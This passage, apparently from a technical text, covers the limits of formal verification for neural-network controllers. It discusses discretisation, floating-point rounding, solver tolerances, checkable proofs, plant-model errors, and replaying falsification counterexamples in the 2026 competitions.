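Akinwande and colleagues warn that a tool's performance in continuous time does not necessarily carry over to discrete time, because the closed loop behaves differently. For example, in the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement for the single pendulum with continuous motion and a new command every 0.05 s. With the same network and starting states, the pendulum violates the requirement under forward Euler, and also when the network acts continuously. A certificate for one version therefore needs a bound on the discretisation error before it applies to another.

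Taylor-model tools such as CROWN-Reach avoid the problem by enclosing the motion during each step. They first look for a box that the state cannot leave before the step ends. For the cart, we can guess that the position stays between −0.2 and 1.8 and the speed between −1 and 1. Inside that box, the position changes by at most 1 in a second and the speed falls by 2, so the cart cannot leave it and the guess is correct. The tool then writes the motion as a polynomial in time and the initial state, and uses the box to bound the polynomial's error. Here the polynomial for the position, $0.8+t-t^2$, is exact. Its maximum over the second is 1.05, so the tool detects the collision.

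### Rounding in the network

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In double precision, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the processor adds up each neuron's inputs, and that order varies between processors and software libraries.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating point error can invalidate a proof. They studied image classifiers that had been verified as safe against small changes to certain images using MIPVerify. For several standard implementations of the same network, they found changes within the allowed limits that made the network misclassify images when it was run.

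In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network for which rounding errors made MIPVerify miss a large region of wrong outputs with each of the three solvers they tried. They argue that a verifier should examine the network as the computer runs it, because even a perfect proof about exact arithmetic would describe a slightly different function.

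Neither result suggests that most certificates are wrong. Zombori and colleagues built their network to exploit numerical errors, whereas trained networks usually tolerate small numerical changes. Their attack matters most when the user has reason to distrust the controller's supplier. Jia and Rinard did not alter the network's weights, but they chose images for which the certified margin was almost zero. A cruise controller with a margin of several metres is much less vulnerable to such errors.

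Small errors can still matter if the closed loop amplifies deviations at every step. They can also make a controller that picks from a short list of commands switch to a different command when two scores are nearly equal.

Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers include conservative bounds on the rounding in both the network and the verifier. They also suggest using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. For a controller, one can also treat the difference between the exact and the computed command as a small disturbance, and prove safety for every disturbance of that size.

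### Tolerances in the solver

A mixed-integer solver accepts a binary variable that is close enough to a whole number. Suppose the tolerance is 0.00001 and the bound constant $u$ in a ReLU's encoding is 10,000. For a neuron that should be off, the solver can set $s=0.00001$ and treat it as zero, so the constraint $z\le u\,s$ allows an output of 0.1 instead of 0.

In the running example, the first and third spike neurons have output weights of 100. If each output can be 0.1 too high, the solver reports a maximum next state of 21.355 instead of 1.355. This particular error only adds behaviours to the model, so 21.355 is still a valid upper bound. But the user may replay the solver's input, find it harmless and wrongly conclude that the controller is safe. The solver may have discarded a real failure elsewhere because its next state was lower than the inflated maximum.

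Tightening the constants and solving again reduces the leak. With the correct bounds for these neurons, none larger than 0.72, it is less than 0.00001. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that they are usually too complex to be verified themselves. Instead, a verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. Checking a counterexample is even easier because it only requires evaluating the network.

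For the running example, the proof could consist of the split on the middle neuron and the straight-line bounds in each half. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, without repeating the verifier's search for the split and the bounds.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present *PICID*, a verifier that writes such proofs in a standard format. More than 99% of the proofs passed an independent checker that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that could have caused the error. When PICID cannot confirm a step numerically, it leaves a marked gap for a more precise solver to fill.

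Proofs can be very large. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37% to 82% on average, and the checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on proofs about a simplified network. Such a proof must also show that the simplified network allows everything the original can do.

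PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the steps that first simplify the problem. The proofs also cover only the network, in exact arithmetic, so the rounding problem that Jia and Rinard found remains. Closed loops are harder to certify. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a first certified proof checker for networks, but predicts that proofs about systems that change over time will need formal libraries for differential equations.

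### Errors in the plant model

The competition's plants are deliberately simple. The single pendulum in Sasaki and colleagues' report has no friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car's commanded acceleration is always −2. The existing certificates do not cover a hard emergency stop at −8, which would bring the lead car to rest after about 4.5 s, within the horizon.

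The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance. At every step, CLIPPER's model adds an error $\varepsilon_t$ from an allowed set $E$ to the plant's rate of change. If the model's error always stays within $E$, the certificate covers the real behaviour at the time steps.

The term $\varepsilon_t$ can also cover wrong parameters. The cruise controller's drag coefficient is 0.0001, so at 33 m/s the drag term is about 0.109. If the true coefficient could be up to twice as high, letting $\varepsilon_t$ range from −0.109 to 0 in the equation for the acceleration would cover every possibility. The requirement would then be harder to prove, and the search would gain a new variable at every step unless the model treats the coefficient as an unknown constant.

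A guarantee that covers only a very small disturbance set gives little protection. The unicycle's acceleration error is at most 0.0001, which would shift the vehicle by only about 0.005 over 10 s if the controller did not correct it. Real motors are unlikely to be that accurate. In simulations, the vehicle also reaches its target region only at the last moment, so a slightly larger error might violate the requirement.

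An engineer also has to show that $E$ is large enough, usually from measurements. Suppose they measure 1,500 independently chosen control steps and the error never exceeds $E$. By the $3/N$ rule, they can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of steps have an error above $E$. Up to 10% of 50-step runs could still contain such an error. The certificate has no confidence level of its own, but in this case it depends on a bound that the measurements establish only statistically.

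### Cameras

In the emergency braking system, where a generative network replaces the camera, a proof covers every image the generator can produce from its allowed inputs. It does not cover fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar obstacle unless the generator can reproduce their effects. Widening the range of allowed inputs would help only if the generator then produced the missing images. An engineer can test the generator by finding the closest image it can produce to each of several new photographs, but this gives evidence only about conditions similar to those photographed.

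Some proofs need no image model. For nearly all the braking-system cells that CLIPPER settled, apparently 1,105 of 1,116, assuming the weakest braking the controller can command was enough. Those proofs hold whatever image the camera produces, although they still depend on the equations for the car's motion and drag. The same approach can protect other controllers. If a separate device limits the command to a range that is always safe, the proof no longer depends on the network or its sensors.

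### Counterexamples have premises too

Some counterexamples in the 2026 falsification competition failed the organisers' replay. One requirement, CC4, is that the last two cars in a line repeatedly stay at least 8 units apart for five seconds. FalCAuN reported violations in all ten trials of CC4, but the replay did not confirm them.

Khandait and colleagues explain that FalCAuN samples signals only at separate moments, 5 seconds apart for this system. If the cars are at least 8 apart from second 1 to second 9, that includes a five-second stretch, but the tool samples the distance only at seconds 0, 5 and 10, and only the sample at second 5 is high enough. Sampling missed the cart's collision with the wall because the requirement there was that something must *always* hold. Here, something must *eventually* happen, so sampling can make the tool report a failure that did not occur.

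Another dispute came from a file format. A requirement for an engine controller applies only when the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. Some inputs were just below this limit, but the exported files rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both sides were correct. Part-X also reported violations in all ten trials of two requirements for the same engine, but the checker confirmed none.

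A successful replay still depends on the simulator's assumptions. Repeating it with a smaller time step can reveal whether a shallow violation comes from numerical error. CORA and JuliaReach can rule out such error by computing reachable sets around the violating run, but these sets come from the plant's equations, so they cannot show that a real airplane would fail in the same way.

### Testing the deployed controller

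A falsifier needs only a system it can run, so it can test the controller's compiled code on the computer that will go into the car, with the real rounding, command limits and any delays. If a simulator still supplies the motion of the cars, its errors remain. Testing with two real cars removes those errors too, but 1,500 five-second tests would take over two hours of driving, plus the time to return the cars to their starting positions. A failed test could also damage the cars, and the results would cover only the road and weather conditions on the day.

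These tests can show that a certificate does not apply even if the controller never fails. After each step, the engineer can compare the measured state with the states that the model and its disturbance set allow. If the difference is too large for sensor error to explain, the model is wrong and the certificate no longer covers the car. The car can run the same comparison in normal use and switch to a simpler controller when its behaviour stops matching the model.
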